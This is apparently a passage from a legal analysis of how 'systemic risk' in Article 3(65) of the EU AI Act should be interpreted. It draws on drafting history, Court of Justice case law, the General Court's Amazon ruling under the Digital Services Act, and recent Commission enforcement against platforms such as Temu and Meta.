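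It is unclear who made the edit. The presidency had asked the ambassadors to endorse the January text subject to revision by the lawyer-linguists, who check the wording of EU laws and its consistency across languages. The ambassadors approved the deal on 2 February, with few last-minute changes, according to a source in Agence Europe's *AI Act, Member States give green light to political agreement*. The edit made it easier to classify a risk as systemic, so it is unlikely to have been a concession to France and Germany, which had pushed for looser rules on the most powerful systems.

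Parliament's March text carries a notice that it had not yet been through legal-linguistic finalisation, which counts against the possibility that a lawyer-linguist made all four edits at once. That finalisation came in April. Parliament published a correction of errors in language and numbering on 16 April, according to DataGuidance's *EU* (2024), and members raised no objection on 24 April, according to Agence Europe's *Latest translated version of ‘AI Act’ approved by MEPs* (2024). The correction left "or due to" in place, so if the phrase was a slip, the specialists either missed it or thought it harmless.

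### Borrowing or stock phrases

Kutterer gives the most direct account of where the rules came from, describing a deal that drew on substance from Parliament's position, structure from the Council's, and elements of the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act. The two tiers of duties follow the Digital Services Act, and the provider's right to contest classification resembles the Digital Markets Act. Kutterer also suggests that the debate about existential risks from AI and the similarity to content moderation likely shaped the result.

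Kutterer's paper is an outside analysis, mostly of the structure of the rules rather than the definition. It does not explain why the ESRB-like formula was removed, because Kutterer worked from the leaked December version, which no longer contained it. Kutterer draws on finance only for the general meaning of systemic risk, as a danger of ripple effects through an ecosystem.

On the night of the deal, Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for the Act, wrote in *Statement by Commissioner Breton* (2023) of "powerful models with systemic impacts across our EU Single Market" and of "clear definitions that give legal certainty". He mentioned neither financial nor platform law as a source. The phrase "across our EU Single Market" suggests that "systemic" meant something like EU-wide, which fits the words "at Union level" then in the definition.

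Some of the resemblances in the definition prove little, because EU drafters often reuse the same phrases. Article 9 of Parliament's March text, for example, requires companies to identify "reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety or fundamental rights. This is close to the December wording, so that part of the definition need not have come from platform law. Article 9 does not, however, account for the phrases "actual or" and "negative effects".

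Borrowing from the Digital Services Act is the better explanation for those words because of the November note. One of its draft recitals on platforms, an early version of what became recital 120, already used the phrase "actual or foreseeable negative effects". The negotiators therefore had this phrase in the same file a week before "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" appeared in the definition. Most likely, somebody copied it and added "reasonably", the AI Act's usual qualifier. It is also less likely that the legislators deliberately set different standards for platforms and models, because the two recitals entered the text at different times and recital 120 describes a duty in another law.

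The evidence of borrowing is strongest for the Digital Markets Act, because the November note has the same classification condition, user figure and wording for rebuttal. The evidence is weaker for the ESRB Regulation, because "potential", "serious" and "negative" are ordinary words and no shared number or procedure supports the match. But the words appear in the same order in definitions of the same term, so borrowing is still more likely than not.

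The drafts therefore support a modest argument against a financial reading of Article 3(65). The negotiators replaced a definition modelled on financial law, though this does not necessarily mean they rejected the financial approach. They may have thought the financial formula too narrow for harms to fundamental rights, or they may have needed somewhere to put the market-impact test after removing it from the classification rule. Either way, a provider who argues that a systemic risk must threaten "serious" economic damage is arguing for a condition in the November draft that the legislators left out of the law.

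## When one EU law may guide the reading of another

EU courts presume that a term means the same thing across closely related laws, but they drop that presumption if the legislators expressed a different intention, and a separate definition is one of the clearest ways to do so. Article 3(65) of the AI Act defines systemic risk separately, so older laws that use the term cannot replace its conditions or add to them. They can still help interpret words in the definition that the AI Act leaves undefined, such as "public health".

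### Wording, context, purpose and origins

The Court of Justice of the European Union set out its usual methods of interpretation in *Wightman v Secretary of State*, a 2018 judgment on whether the United Kingdom could cancel its notice to leave the EU. The Court considers a provision's wording, objectives and context, as well as EU law as a whole. The provision's origins may also be relevant.

The British government's notes to the *European Union (Withdrawal) Act 2018* (2018) describe a stricter order, in which a court starts with the words and usually goes no further if they are clear. If they are ambiguous, the court can look at the purpose stated in the recitals, the legal basis of the EU act and the other language versions. Article 3(65) is ambiguous enough, for example about what "their reach" refers to, that a court would probably have to look beyond its wording under either approach.

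Context may be the most important of these methods. In the Bologna Law Review, Petric argues that arguments from context are essential to how the Court uses all the others. Petric calls the Court "contextualist" and objects to the common description of it as "teleological", meaning led by purpose.

When the rest of the AI Act and the Digital Services Act point to different readings of Article 3(65), the AI Act should carry more weight because it is the closer context. For example, a lawyer might rely on Article 34 of the Digital Services Act, which is about the risks of a service, to argue that a model cannot pose a systemic risk before anyone outside the company uses it. Article 55 of the AI Act should defeat that argument because it refers to development.

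Drafting history has less weight. In *Judgment of the Court (Grand Chamber)* (2011), usually known as the Premier League judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union used it to help explain words in the final text. The Court cited the Council's formal position on a copyright directive to help establish the purpose of an exception, and again to explain why a recital contained a particular limit. It also cited the Commission's explanatory memorandum to confirm that showing a work on a screen can count as communicating it.

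All of these were official documents from the legislative procedure. For the AI Act, the Council's notes of November 2023 and January 2024 are therefore safer evidence than the compromise text of 6 December, which a think tank published. A court cannot use any draft to restore a condition that the legislators removed. The December wording "and with" helps explain why the final sentence is awkward, but it does not allow a court to read "or" as "and".

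### "For the purposes of this Regulation"

The European Union's *Article 3 Definitions* (2024) begins its list of definitions with "For the purposes of this Regulation", so "systemic risk" has the Article 3(65) meaning throughout the AI Act but not in other laws. A social network therefore could not escape its duties under the Digital Services Act by arguing that its risks are unrelated to high-impact capabilities.

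The opening words do not stop a court from using other laws to understand the definition. Article 3 does not define "public health", "fundamental rights" or "significant", so a court has to look elsewhere for their meaning.

The legal services of Parliament, the Council and the Commission wrote the European Union's *Joint Practical Guide* (2015) for people who draft EU laws. The guide says an act might define a term because the term has several meanings and only one should apply, or because the act needs a narrower or wider meaning than the normal one. By 2023 "systemic risk" had one meaning in financial law and another in platform law, so the AI Act's drafters had good reason to define it.

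The guide adds that a definition must not contradict the ordinary meaning of the term. A provider could use this to argue that a systemic risk must involve some kind of system, and that harm to a few isolated people is not enough. That is a reasonable objection to a very broad reading, but it doesn't show that the system must be financial.

### One meaning across related laws

The Premier League judgment is the best authority for giving a term in one law the meaning it has in another. English pubs were using foreign decoder cards to show football matches cheaply. One question was whether a pub that shows a broadcast to its customers makes a "communication to the public". The EU's Copyright Directive lets authors authorise or prohibit such communication but does not define the phrase.

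The Court first read the phrase broadly because the directive aims at a high level of protection for authors. It then turned to context. According to recital 20, the directive builds on principles and rules in earlier intellectual property directives. In paragraph 188 the Court concluded that, "in those circumstances" and because EU law should be unified and coherent, concepts in that group of directives must have the same meaning unless the legislature has expressed a different intention "in a specific legislative context".

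Applying this, the Court looked to a related directive, which counts making recorded sounds audible to the public as communication. It found no sign that the legislature had intended something different in the Copyright Directive, and held that the pub owner communicates the broadcast to the public.

This helps the case for reading Article 3(65) with the Digital Services Act, but the AI Act differs from the Copyright Directive in two important ways. The Copyright Directive left the phrase undefined, whereas the AI Act defines "systemic risk". The Copyright Directive also expressly builds on the earlier directives, while recital 118 of the AI Act describes the Act only as "complementing" the duties of online services, which is a looser connection.

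A supporter of the wider use could reply that the unity and coherence of EU law matter outside copyright too. The Digital Services Act and the AI Act are only two years apart, and the Commission enforces both against some of the same companies. This is a fair argument for giving undefined words such as "public health" the same meaning in both. It is much weaker for the term "systemic risk", because defining it differently shows a different intention.

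In the Premier League judgment, the Court also held that a related law, the Satellite Broadcasting Directive, had no bearing on the legality of the temporary copies that a decoder and television make. The Court reasoned that the directive sets only minimum rules on certain matters and provides no criteria for judging such copies. The same objection applies to the Digital Markets Act, which has criteria for the size of a company but none for the seriousness of a risk.

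### Different meanings in neighbouring laws

The main authority on the other side is *María Martínez Sala v Freistaat Bayern*, decided by the Court of Justice of the European Union in 1998. Martínez Sala, a Spanish national, had lived in Germany since 1968. In 1993 Bavaria refused her a child-raising allowance because she had neither German nationality nor a residence permit. Her rights depended partly on whether she was a "worker" under a 1968 regulation on free movement or an "employed person" under a 1971 regulation on social security.

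In paragraph 31 the Court held that EU law has no single definition of "worker" and that the definition varies with the area in which it is applied. Under the free-movement rules, a worker is someone who performs services for another person, under that person's direction, in return for pay. Under the social security regulation, a person qualifies if a social security scheme covers them, even for a single risk and even without an employment relationship. Someone can therefore qualify under one regulation and not the other.

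Eurofound, the EU agency for living and working conditions, attributes such differences to the policy objectives behind each definition. Free movement requires a broad idea of work, so that member states cannot exclude people through their own definitions. Social security rules have to work with insurance schemes.

This case is closer to the AI Act than Premier League is in two ways. The social security regulation had its own definition, which applied "for the purposes of the implementation of that regulation", almost the same words that open Article 3 of the AI Act. The two regulations also had similar subject matter, since both concerned people who move between member states. That similarity was not enough to give "worker" the same meaning in both.

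The judgment also shows that two laws can cover the same facts without sharing a definition. The Court held that the German allowance was both a "family benefit" under the social security regulation and a "social advantage" under the free-movement regulation. Similarly, widespread AI-generated election disinformation could be a systemic risk under both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. That would not make the two terms equivalent, and a company would still have to apply each law's own conditions.

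The two judgments are compatible, because the Court had to find a meaning for the undefined phrase "communication to the public" in one and apply an existing definition of "worker" in the other. "Systemic risk" in the AI Act is more like "worker", because Article 3(65) defines it, but the undefined words within that definition are more like "communication to the public".

### The drafters' rule on consistent terms

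The European Union's drafting guide supports reading laws together. Under Guideline 6, drafters should use the same terms for the same concepts and avoid using identical terms for different ones. This applies within an act and to "all other acts in the same field", and terminology should in general match the legislation already in force. If the drafters of the AI Act followed the rule, they used "systemic risk" because they meant the same concept as in earlier laws.

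"Systemic risk" has different meanings in financial law and platform law, so no drafter could have been consistent with both. In a case brought by Amazon, the General Court refused to read the financial meaning into the Digital Services Act. The guide's words "in the same field" favour the Digital Services Act, which also regulates digital technology, but the guide is advice to drafters and does not bind a court.

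Three other parts of the guide are useful in arguments about Article 3(65):

- **Changed wording.** The guide warns drafters not to repeat existing law, because any departure from the original wording can suggest that they wanted a different result. A provider could cite this to give weight to "reasonably", which the Digital Services Act's phrase lacks. But the warning is about restating a rule that already applies, and Article 3(65) uses old words to make a new rule.
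- **Unmarked quotations.** Drafters should tell translators when they reuse existing wording, because otherwise translators may translate it freely. If the AI Act and the Digital Services Act use different words in another language for what is the same phrase in English, that may only mean that nobody told the translators. It would be weak evidence of a different meaning.
- **Unclear provisions.** The guide warns that the Court may interpret unclear provisions restrictively, including wording that negotiators left ambiguous in order to reach a deal. This is probably a provider's best general argument for a narrow reading. The answer is that the AI Act aims at a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and in Premier League a similar aim of high protection led the Court to a broad reading.

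### What an express borrowing looks like

EU legislators can import a definition by citing the law that contains it. In 2010 they founded three financial supervisors, for banking, insurance and securities, and the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1093/2010* (2010) created the banking one. The European Union's *Article 22 General provisions on systemic risk* requires a supervisor to consider systemic risk "as defined by Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010", the ESRB Regulation, so the financial meaning clearly applies there.

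Article 22 also shows how referring to a definition differs from copying its words. According to the drafting guide, a reference to another EU act normally follows later amendments to that act. So when the legislators rewrote the ESRB definition in 2019, the systemic risk that the supervisors must consider changed too. But the next sentence of Article 22 copies words from the 2010 definition, including "serious negative consequences", and applies them to the internal market and the real economy. The version of Article 22 in force since January 2020 still has this older wording.

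Article 3(65) of the AI Act does not refer to the ESRB Regulation or the Digital Services Act. The drafters copied any wording they took from those laws, so later amendments to either law will not automatically change the definition.

The missing reference is also some evidence that the drafters did not want to adopt the financial meaning. Elsewhere in Article 3, for example, they defined "personal data" by reference to the EU's data protection regulation. The July 2026 amendments likewise define small and medium-sized enterprises by reference to a Commission recommendation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the drafting guide also advises keeping references to a minimum so that people can understand an act without consulting others.

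The AI Act's lack of a reference to the Digital Services Act matters less than its lack of one to the ESRB Regulation, which had a definition the drafters could have imported. The Digital Services Act has no express definition of systemic risk, as CMPF points out, so the drafters could have referred only to its list of harms, which they would have had to adapt for AI models.

### The AI Act's own link to the Digital Services Act

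The AI Act connects the two regimes in the European Union's *Recital 118 AI Act and Digital Services Act when embedding AI models*, which covers AI systems and models embedded in very large online platforms or search engines. To the extent that a model is embedded in this way, it falls under the Digital Services Act's risk-management rules. The corresponding duties under the AI Act should then "be presumed to be fulfilled", unless significant systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover emerge and are identified in the model.

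The presumption makes sense only if the two laws overlap a great deal, because a platform's assessment of entirely different dangers could not stand in for the one the AI Act requires. The recital also uses "systemic risks" for both laws without distinguishing two senses. It is the best evidence in the AI Act itself that platform law can help interpret Article 3(65).

The exception, by contrast, makes sense only if a model can pose systemic risks that the Digital Services Act does not cover. The AI Act's concept of systemic risk must therefore be broader than the platform list in at least some cases. If Article 34 of the Digital Services Act were a complete list of the risks under Article 3(65), the exception would never apply.

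The recital does not explain why a risk might fall outside the Digital Services Act. That Act's list might omit the kind of harm, or the harm might be listed but come from somewhere other than the platform, such as the model's development or another company's product that uses the same model. The second possibility is probably more important in practice, because the Digital Services Act's categories are broad but cover only risks that stem from the platform's own service.

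The words "to the extent that" similarly limit the presumption. If a company builds a model into its own social network and also sells thousands of software firms access to the model, the network's risk assessment can support the presumption for the model's use on the network, but the Commission can learn little from it about the software firms. The presumption is even harder to apply when the platform and the model's provider are different companies, because the platform does the risk assessment while the provider has the duties under Article 55.

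A provider also has reason to be careful about relying on the presumption at all, because it appears in a recital. Under the EU's drafting guide, recitals should not contain binding rules, and Article 55 contains no exemption for embedded models. Legislators can write into an article that compliance with one law reduces duties under another, as they did for certain high-risk AI systems in the EU's July 2026 amendments. Under those amendments, the Commission may limit some of the AI Act's requirements where product legislation gives equivalent or higher protection, but only by adopting a legal act that specifies the systems and requirements affected.

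The same amendments suggest that the legislators still see the assessments under the two laws as separate. Under recital 32, the officials who examine a platform's assessment under the Digital Services Act may ask the AI Office for its opinion on an "earlier or parallel risk assessment" under the AI Act. The AI Office also keeps its power to investigate breaches afterwards. If both laws required the same risk assessment, a parallel one would be pointless.

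Recital 118 was already in the compromise text that the member states' ambassadors endorsed on 2 February 2024, according to an online edition of the European Union (2024) text. The edit that made reach an alternative to the listed harms came only in March, and Article 34 of the Digital Services Act has no category for reach alone. The gap between the two laws may therefore be wider than the recital's drafters expected.

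### Four questions for any transfer of meaning

Anyone who wants to carry a meaning from an older law into Article 3(65) should be able to answer four questions:

1. **Are the words the same?** A close match is a reason to look at the older law, and a match in several languages is a better one. If the words differ, the argument needs other support, such as a draft that shows where the phrase came from.
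2. **Do the words have the same function?** "Public health" names an interest to protect in both the AI Act and the Digital Services Act. "Significant impact" on the market fails this test, because the Digital Markets Act uses it to identify powerful companies.
3. **Are the purposes close?** The copyright directives in Premier League shared the aim of protecting authors. The regulations in Martínez Sala both helped people who moved between countries, but one was about access to work and equal treatment while the other was about insurance. The comparison should therefore be between the purposes of the particular rules, since almost any two EU laws have some general aim in common.
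4. **Does the AI Act define the term differently?** If it does, its definition prevails, even if the answer to the other three questions is yes. An older law may help to choose between two meanings that the words of Article 3(65) can bear, but it cannot add a condition or remove one.

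## How the General Court refused a financial reading of the Digital Services Act

*Amazon v Commission* (Case T-367/23) is the closest an EU court has come to deciding whether "systemic" means the same in digital law as in finance. On 19 November 2025 the General Court (2025) rejected Amazon's argument that online marketplaces cannot pose systemic risks because, unlike banks, they do not form an interconnected system. The Court held that the Digital Services Act concerns risks to society that could affect a significant part of the EU's population.

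The ruling makes it harder to argue that "systemic" in the AI Act requires anything like a series of bank failures. But the Court was not interpreting the AI Act, and both Amazon and the Commission have appealed.

### Amazon's challenge to the law

In February 2023 Amazon published figures showing that Amazon Store, its online shop for its own goods and those of other sellers, had more than 45 million average monthly active recipients in the EU. The Commission designated the store a very large online platform on 25 April 2023. Amazon did not dispute that the store met the 45 million threshold.

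Amazon instead raised a plea of illegality, which lets a company challenging a decision argue that the general rule on which the decision is based is invalid. The rule here was Article 33(1) of the Digital Services Act, which applies the strictest duties to platforms above the user threshold.

The Commission and BEUC, a European consumer organisation, said the Court should not consider this plea at all. They argued that Amazon was really complaining about the duties in Articles 34 to 43, which had no direct legal connection with the designation. The Court disagreed, because the Commission had applied the test in Article 33(1) when it designated the store. The Commission's appeal is about this procedural point.

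Amazon relied on five rights in the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, and the meaning of "systemic" came up mainly under the freedom to conduct a business. The Court accepted that the duties interfere with this freedom, since they can be expensive and technically complex. Amazon argued that the interference was unjustified because the duties exist to reduce systemic risks and marketplaces do not cause any.

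### The comparison with banks

Amazon argued, in the Court's summary at paragraph 69, that financial institutions form a "global financial system" because their businesses are interconnected. It said that marketplaces do not depend on one another, so they do not form a system, and without a system there can be no systemic risk. Amazon added that marketplaces do not form a system with social networks or search services either, and that there is no risk of contagion between them.

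Amazon's description of its industry is plausible. If a large marketplace closed, its rivals would probably gain customers, whereas a failing bank can leave other banks unpaid.

The Court did not dispute the description but held in paragraph 70 that it was irrelevant. The Digital Services Act seeks to reduce systemic risks to the whole of society that "could affect a significant part of the population" of the EU, not to prevent risks that marketplaces pose as parts of a "system". Marketplaces can therefore be independent of each other and still pose some of the systemic risks in Article 34(1).

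The Court relied for this on recital 76, which it had quoted in paragraph 64. According to the recital, very large platforms may cause societal risks that differ in scope and impact from those of smaller platforms. Once a platform reaches 45 million users, 10% of the EU's population, its systemic risks may have a disproportionate impact.

In paragraph 63 the Court also quoted recital 75, which explains that very large platforms need special duties because they are important to public debate, trade and the spread of information "due to their reach", in particular as expressed in their number of users. Article 3(65) of the AI Act contains the same phrase, so it matches recital 75 more closely than recital 76, which refers to "significant reach". The match could be accidental, because the AI Act's phrase began as "due to its reach" in the classification rule of November 2023.

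The Court did not cite the ESRB Regulation or any other financial law, and it did not examine what "systemic risk" means in finance. Its answer to Amazon's comparison takes up one of the judgment's 212 paragraphs. The Court of Justice of the European Union's press release, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025), does not mention banks and refers only to "systemic risks to society".

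### The risks that marketplaces pose

Amazon also made the factual argument that advertisements and customer comments on a marketplace are mostly about products, so they do not endanger elections, public health or fundamental rights. The Court replied that Amazon did not deny that people could use advertisements and comments to spread illegal, political or religious content. Amazon's advertising rules prohibit political campaigns, discriminatory content and pictures of children cycling without helmets.

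Amazon accepted that sellers could offer illegal products on marketplaces but claimed that dangerous products would not "spread" faster on a large one. The Court found no evidence for this and added that a platform with more users lets more people obtain the product. On this view, a risk can be systemic because one platform directly exposes many people to the same harm, even if no harm passes from one company to another.

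The Court concluded that the legislators had made no "manifest error" in considering that marketplaces with 45 million users may pose various systemic risks. It did not find that Amazon Store itself was dangerous. Manifest error is a lenient test that EU courts use when legislators have made complex political, economic and social choices. Paragraph 70 does not depend on this test, however, because there the Court was interpreting the regulation's aim.

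### Scale and risks within one member state

Amazon also argued, under the right to equal treatment, that it makes no sense to impose extra duties on large marketplaces when illegal products are more common on small ones. The Court answered in paragraph 145 that even if Amazon's checks had worked so far, a marketplace with 45 million users could expose a significant part of the EU to illegal content in future. That possibility is enough for a systemic risk under Article 34(1)(a). In paragraph 146 the Court repeated that the risks of large marketplaces differ from those of small ones in scale and impact.

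Amazon next complained that a platform in a single member state can escape the duties even if much of that country uses it. It argued that some systemic risks, such as those to the democratic process, are national. The Court replied in paragraph 149 that Amazon had not explained why these risks are national, given that the EU has its own democratic process. In paragraph 150 it added that platforms present in only one member state, with fewer than 45 million users, are "less likely" to cause systemic risks at EU level.

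In *What makes a risk “systemic”?*, an analysis for the DSA Observatory, Palumbo takes these paragraphs to mean that a risk can arise at EU level even if it affects users in only one member state. The words "less likely" allow this reading. But the Court was explaining why the legislators could choose a threshold based on user numbers, and it did not decide when harm in one country becomes a risk for the whole EU.

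This could matter under the AI Act, because Article 55 covers systemic risks "at Union level". If a model helped someone interfere in one country's election, the provider could not rely on *Amazon* to dismiss the danger as purely national, nor could the Commission rely on it to prove that the danger exists at EU level.

The Court also quoted the Commission's impact assessment for the Digital Services Act when it explained why the law treats marketplaces differently from shops that sell only their own goods. The assessment describes very large platforms as "playing a systemic role for millions of citizens and businesses" and attributes their greater impact on society and the single market to the size of their audience. "Systemic" here refers to how many people and businesses use one platform, not to links between platforms.

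### Zalando and the user threshold

Two months before *Amazon*, the General Court dismissed a similar challenge by Zalando, an online fashion retailer, in Case T-348/23. The Commission had found that Zalando's platform had more than 83 million monthly users, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Court dismisses Zalando’s EU challenge* (2025). Zalando argued, among other things, that counting users is a poor way to identify platforms that pose systemic risks and that a qualitative test would be better.

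The Court held that the number of users is an appropriate criterion. Garot, in *On the importance of “average monthly active recipients” (AMAR)*, notes that the Court compared marketplaces with social media in paragraph 138 and seemed to accept that some platforms pose greater risks than others. This did not help Zalando because, as Palumbo explains, the Court saw no need to assess qualitatively whether a particular service actually causes systemic risks. The judgment contains very little else about systemic risk.

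In *Amazon*, the company and a German e-commerce association proposed either qualitative criteria or a simple presumption like the one in the Digital Markets Act. The Court answered that such criteria would delay the duties and use up the Commission's resources.

Article 52 of the AI Act comes close to the system Amazon wanted, because it lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risks. A provider could therefore use an argument about the meaning of "systemic" to take a single model out of the regulated category, whereas Amazon could use such an argument only to attack the validity of the Digital Services Act.

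### How much of the financial analogy survives

According to Palumbo, the Court had to choose between two meanings of "systemic". The word could describe a risk's origin in a system of connected institutions, or how far its effects reach. Palumbo concludes that the Court chose the second, which made the concept more independent of finance. Interconnectedness still counts, but only if it adds to the scale and impact of a risk. Palumbo welcomes this as a partial break with the habit of interpreting the Digital Services Act through financial regulation, which had also influenced readings of the AI Act.

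Stanescu (2026) replies in *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* that this goes too far. Stanescu, whose earlier working paper the DSA Observatory post had criticised, accepts that the Court moved away from a narrow contagion model, but argues that it rejected only the idea that interconnectedness is a necessary condition.

Stanescu argues that the Digital Services Act still resembles financial law in how it supervises companies. The Act puts heavier duties on companies whose scale makes them especially important, and it requires them to act before harm occurs. Courts review those duties lightly because the legislators had to act under uncertainty. Stanescu calls this style of regulation "macroprudential", the term for financial supervision of the system as a whole.

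Paragraph 70 gives both Palumbo and Stanescu some support on the definition itself. The Court described the regulation's aim without mentioning membership of a system, which favours Palumbo. But it concluded only that the independence of marketplaces does not rule out systemic risks, which is closer to Stanescu's reading. The practical difference is small. If a failure spread from platform to platform and harmed a large part of the population, both could call the risk systemic because of the number of people affected.

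The judgment gives less support to Stanescu's argument about supervision. Heavier duties for large companies and action before harm are real similarities, but not specific to finance. The Digital Markets Act also puts special duties on large companies, and product-safety law is meant to prevent harm.

Light review is also used outside finance. The cases that the General Court cited for it include disputes about tobacco, mineral water and health claims for glucose, and none is about banking. However, the Court applied a stricter test when it considered the right to privacy, which protects confidential business information. It asked whether the interference went beyond what was "strictly necessary".

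Stanescu is therefore right that the Court did not reject every comparison with financial supervision, but wrong to say the judgment preserves one, because the Court never considered that comparison. A similarity in supervision would not help much with Article 3(65) of the AI Act anyway. It may explain why the EU gives some companies heavier duties, but a provider could not use it to work out which dangers count as systemic.

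The two also disagree about whether Article 34(1) is a complete list of systemic risks, which the Court did not expressly decide.

### What *Amazon* leaves open under the AI Act

*Amazon* can be used against the argument that a risk cannot be "systemic" under the AI Act unless it spreads through an interconnected system. The General Court refused to infer that condition from the word alone in the Digital Services Act, a closely related law. The same court would hear a provider's challenge to a Commission decision under the AI Act, so its reasoning in *Amazon* would probably carry weight.

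But the Court relied on recital 76 of the Digital Services Act to reach its answer, and the AI Act has its own definition and recitals. Article 3(65) of the AI Act refers to effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", words with no equivalent in the Digital Services Act. A provider can still argue that a systemic risk must be able to spread in some way. *Amazon* neither supports nor rules out that argument, which has to be based on those words in Article 3(65).

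Amazon could plausibly argue that marketplaces are independent of each other, but the provider of a model that thousands of other companies build into their products would find it harder to argue that no system exists. A provider that uses its model mainly inside its own business could make that argument more easily.

The Commission should be equally careful with the positive half of paragraph 70. The AI Act requires a systemic risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, a requirement the Digital Services Act does not have. The Commission would be ignoring that requirement if it argued that any risk to a significant part of the EU's population is systemic under the AI Act.

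Recital 110 of the AI Act counts strongly against an argument a provider might make, that a risk is systemic only if it could affect 10% of the EU population, or about 45 million people. The recital includes a chain reaction that affects up to an entire city, and no EU city has anywhere near that many people. The Digital Services Act also uses the 10% figure to determine which platforms have the strictest duties, not to measure individual risks.

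The *Amazon* judgment also came about 18 months after the legislators adopted the AI Act, so it cannot show what they meant by "systemic risk" in 2024.

OpenAI may now have to work with both concepts of systemic risk. The Commission designated ChatGPT under the Digital Services Act in 2026, according to Law360's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox ID'd For Extra EU Digital Safeguards*, so OpenAI has to assess ChatGPT's systemic risks as the General Court understands them. Its most capable models remain subject to Article 3(65) of the AI Act. The presumption in recital 118 of that Act could reduce the duplication, but only for the models' use within ChatGPT.

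### The appeals and later rulings

Tar (2026) reported in February, in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*, that Amazon had appealed to the Court of Justice. Public reports do not make clear which parts of the judgment Amazon disputes, so paragraph 70 may not be at issue. The Court of Justice could review that paragraph if Amazon disputes it, because appeals cover questions of law and the meaning of "systemic risk" is a question of law.

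The Commission has appealed too, in Case C-47/26 P, even though it won. Peers (2026), in *Digital Services Act*, describes this as a cross-appeal. The Commission argues that the General Court was wrong to let Amazon use a plea of illegality against certain provisions of the Digital Services Act, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). This argument does not concern the meaning of "systemic".

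The Commission's appeal could still weaken paragraph 70. If the Court of Justice agrees that the General Court should never have considered the plea, the passage on systemic risk would no longer be necessary to the result. Lawyers could then dismiss it as a comment on a question that was not properly before the General Court, even though nobody had shown it to be wrong. Zalando has also appealed, and neither appeal appears to have led to a judgment by early December 2026.

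In the main later ruling on a designation, the General Court said little about the concept of systemic risk. On 14 October 2026, in Case T-134/24, it dismissed a challenge by Technius, the company behind the adult site Stripchat. Punto Informatico's *Stripchat deve rispettare il DSA* explains that the main dispute was about how to count users. Technius claimed 31.8 million a month, while the Commission estimated about 62 million and said the company had left out very short visits. The Court accepted the Commission's method.

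InfoEUROPA's *Sentencia TGUE. Asunto T-134/24. Technius LTD/Comisión* (2026) reproduces the official keywords, which include legal certainty, equal treatment and the duty to give reasons, but not the meaning of systemic risk. The Commission had already ended Stripchat's designation in May 2025, but the Court found that Technius still had an interest in a ruling. Technius can appeal the judgment.

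Other cases may not clarify the concept soon. The General Court removed the challenges by XVideos and XNXX from its register in February 2026, and Pornhub's challenge, Case T-138/24, was still pending in mid-2026, according to Garot. X has challenged a €120 million fine from December 2025, the first under the Digital Services Act. But as Peers explains, that decision concerned deceptive blue ticks, researchers' access to data and X's advertising repository, not how X assesses systemic risks.

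## Reading the harms and the market reach with platform law

In Article 3(65) of the AI Act, "negative effects" has the same function as in the Digital Services Act, so practice under that older law can show a provider how to assess a harm. The Digital Markets Act is a poor guide to "significant impact" on the market. The phrase comes from that Act's test of a company's commercial weight, and only small parts of the test make sense for a model's risk.

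### How the Commission applies Article 34

"Negative effects" does fairly well on the four questions. The wording is the same in both laws, except that the AI Act adds "reasonably". Both laws use the phrase to connect a company's product to an interest that the law protects, such as public health. Their purposes are close, since both require large companies to look for dangers to the public before anyone gets hurt. The AI Act defines systemic risk but not "negative effects", so the older law could help interpret the phrase.

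The Digital Services Act doesn't define "systemic risk" either. Article 34 instead gives platforms a method for assessing it. Their assessments must be specific to their services and take account of each risk's severity and probability. Most of what the Commission has added so far concerns how well companies follow that method.

In May 2026 the Commission fined Temu, an online marketplace, €200 million over its assessment of the risks from illegal products. According to Digital Watch's *European Commission fines Temu €200 million under DSA*, Temu had relied on general information about e-commerce instead of evidence from its own platform. It had also significantly underestimated how likely EU consumers were to encounter illegal products. The European Commission (2026) gave Temu until 28 August to submit a plan for correcting the assessment.

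The Commission made a similar complaint about Meta on 3 December 2026, over scam advertisements on Facebook and Instagram. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says that Meta did not properly assess the "severity and probability" of the risk. According to the Commission, Meta had not looked closely enough at tactics that scammers use repeatedly, such as AI-generated images of public figures who seem to recommend an investment, and the risk had stayed largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual assessments. These findings are preliminary, and Meta can still respond.

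Neither case clarifies what "negative effects" means. Both appear to concern the spread of illegal content, the only category of systemic risk that Article 34(1) lists without mentioning effects. The December 2025 decision against X concerned other duties. No final decision appears to have interpreted "negative effects" so far.

The cases on addictive design are more likely to do so, because they concern minors and well-being, where Article 34(1) does refer to negative effects. Peers lists a preliminary finding against TikTok on addictive design. MediaPost's *EU Commission Report Finds Instagram, Facebook Violate Digital Services Act* (2026) describes a July finding, which also appears to be preliminary, about infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalised recommendations. The Commission is also investigating Temu's design. Jahangir (2026), in *EU Tests Limits of Platform ‘Risk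 Assessments’ with €200 Million Temu Fine*, notes that the May decision closed only one of four strands, and that the strand on addictive design could cover Temu's countdown timers and spin-the-wheel rewards.

Article 35(2) of the Digital Services Act requires the European Board for Digital Services, a group of national regulators, to publish a yearly report with the Commission on the most prominent and recurrent systemic risks. The first came out in November 2025. These reports draw largely on what the platforms themselves report, so a risk's inclusion shows that companies treat it as systemic, not that it meets a legal test. "Recurrent" also fits AI models poorly, because some of the most serious risks of advanced models, such as help with building a biological weapon, may never have materialised.

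A model provider can still learn from the Temu and Meta cases. A provider that judged its model's cyberattack risk from published research on language models in general, without testing the model itself, would be making Temu's mistake. If it tested only for crude requests and ignored the methods attackers are known to use, it would be making Meta's. Article 55 of the AI Act already requires providers to evaluate their models, so the platform cases mainly help show what a careful evaluation looks like. They don't help a provider decide which dangers are systemic.

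That decision requires some idea of what counts as failure. Broughton Micova and Calef (2023), in *Elements for Effective Systemic Risk Assessment under the DSA*, argue that without a benchmark for systemic failure, nobody can tell what counts as a negative effect or which remedy is appropriate. They wrote for the Centre on Regulation in Europe, a think tank whose members include Amazon and Google. They say finance has a calculable benchmark, but the EU has no agreed picture of the ideal condition in many of the areas that Article 34 covers. For example, it is hard to say how much civic discourse must deteriorate before a platform has failed. They suggest developing benchmarks gradually, through a process that includes many different groups.

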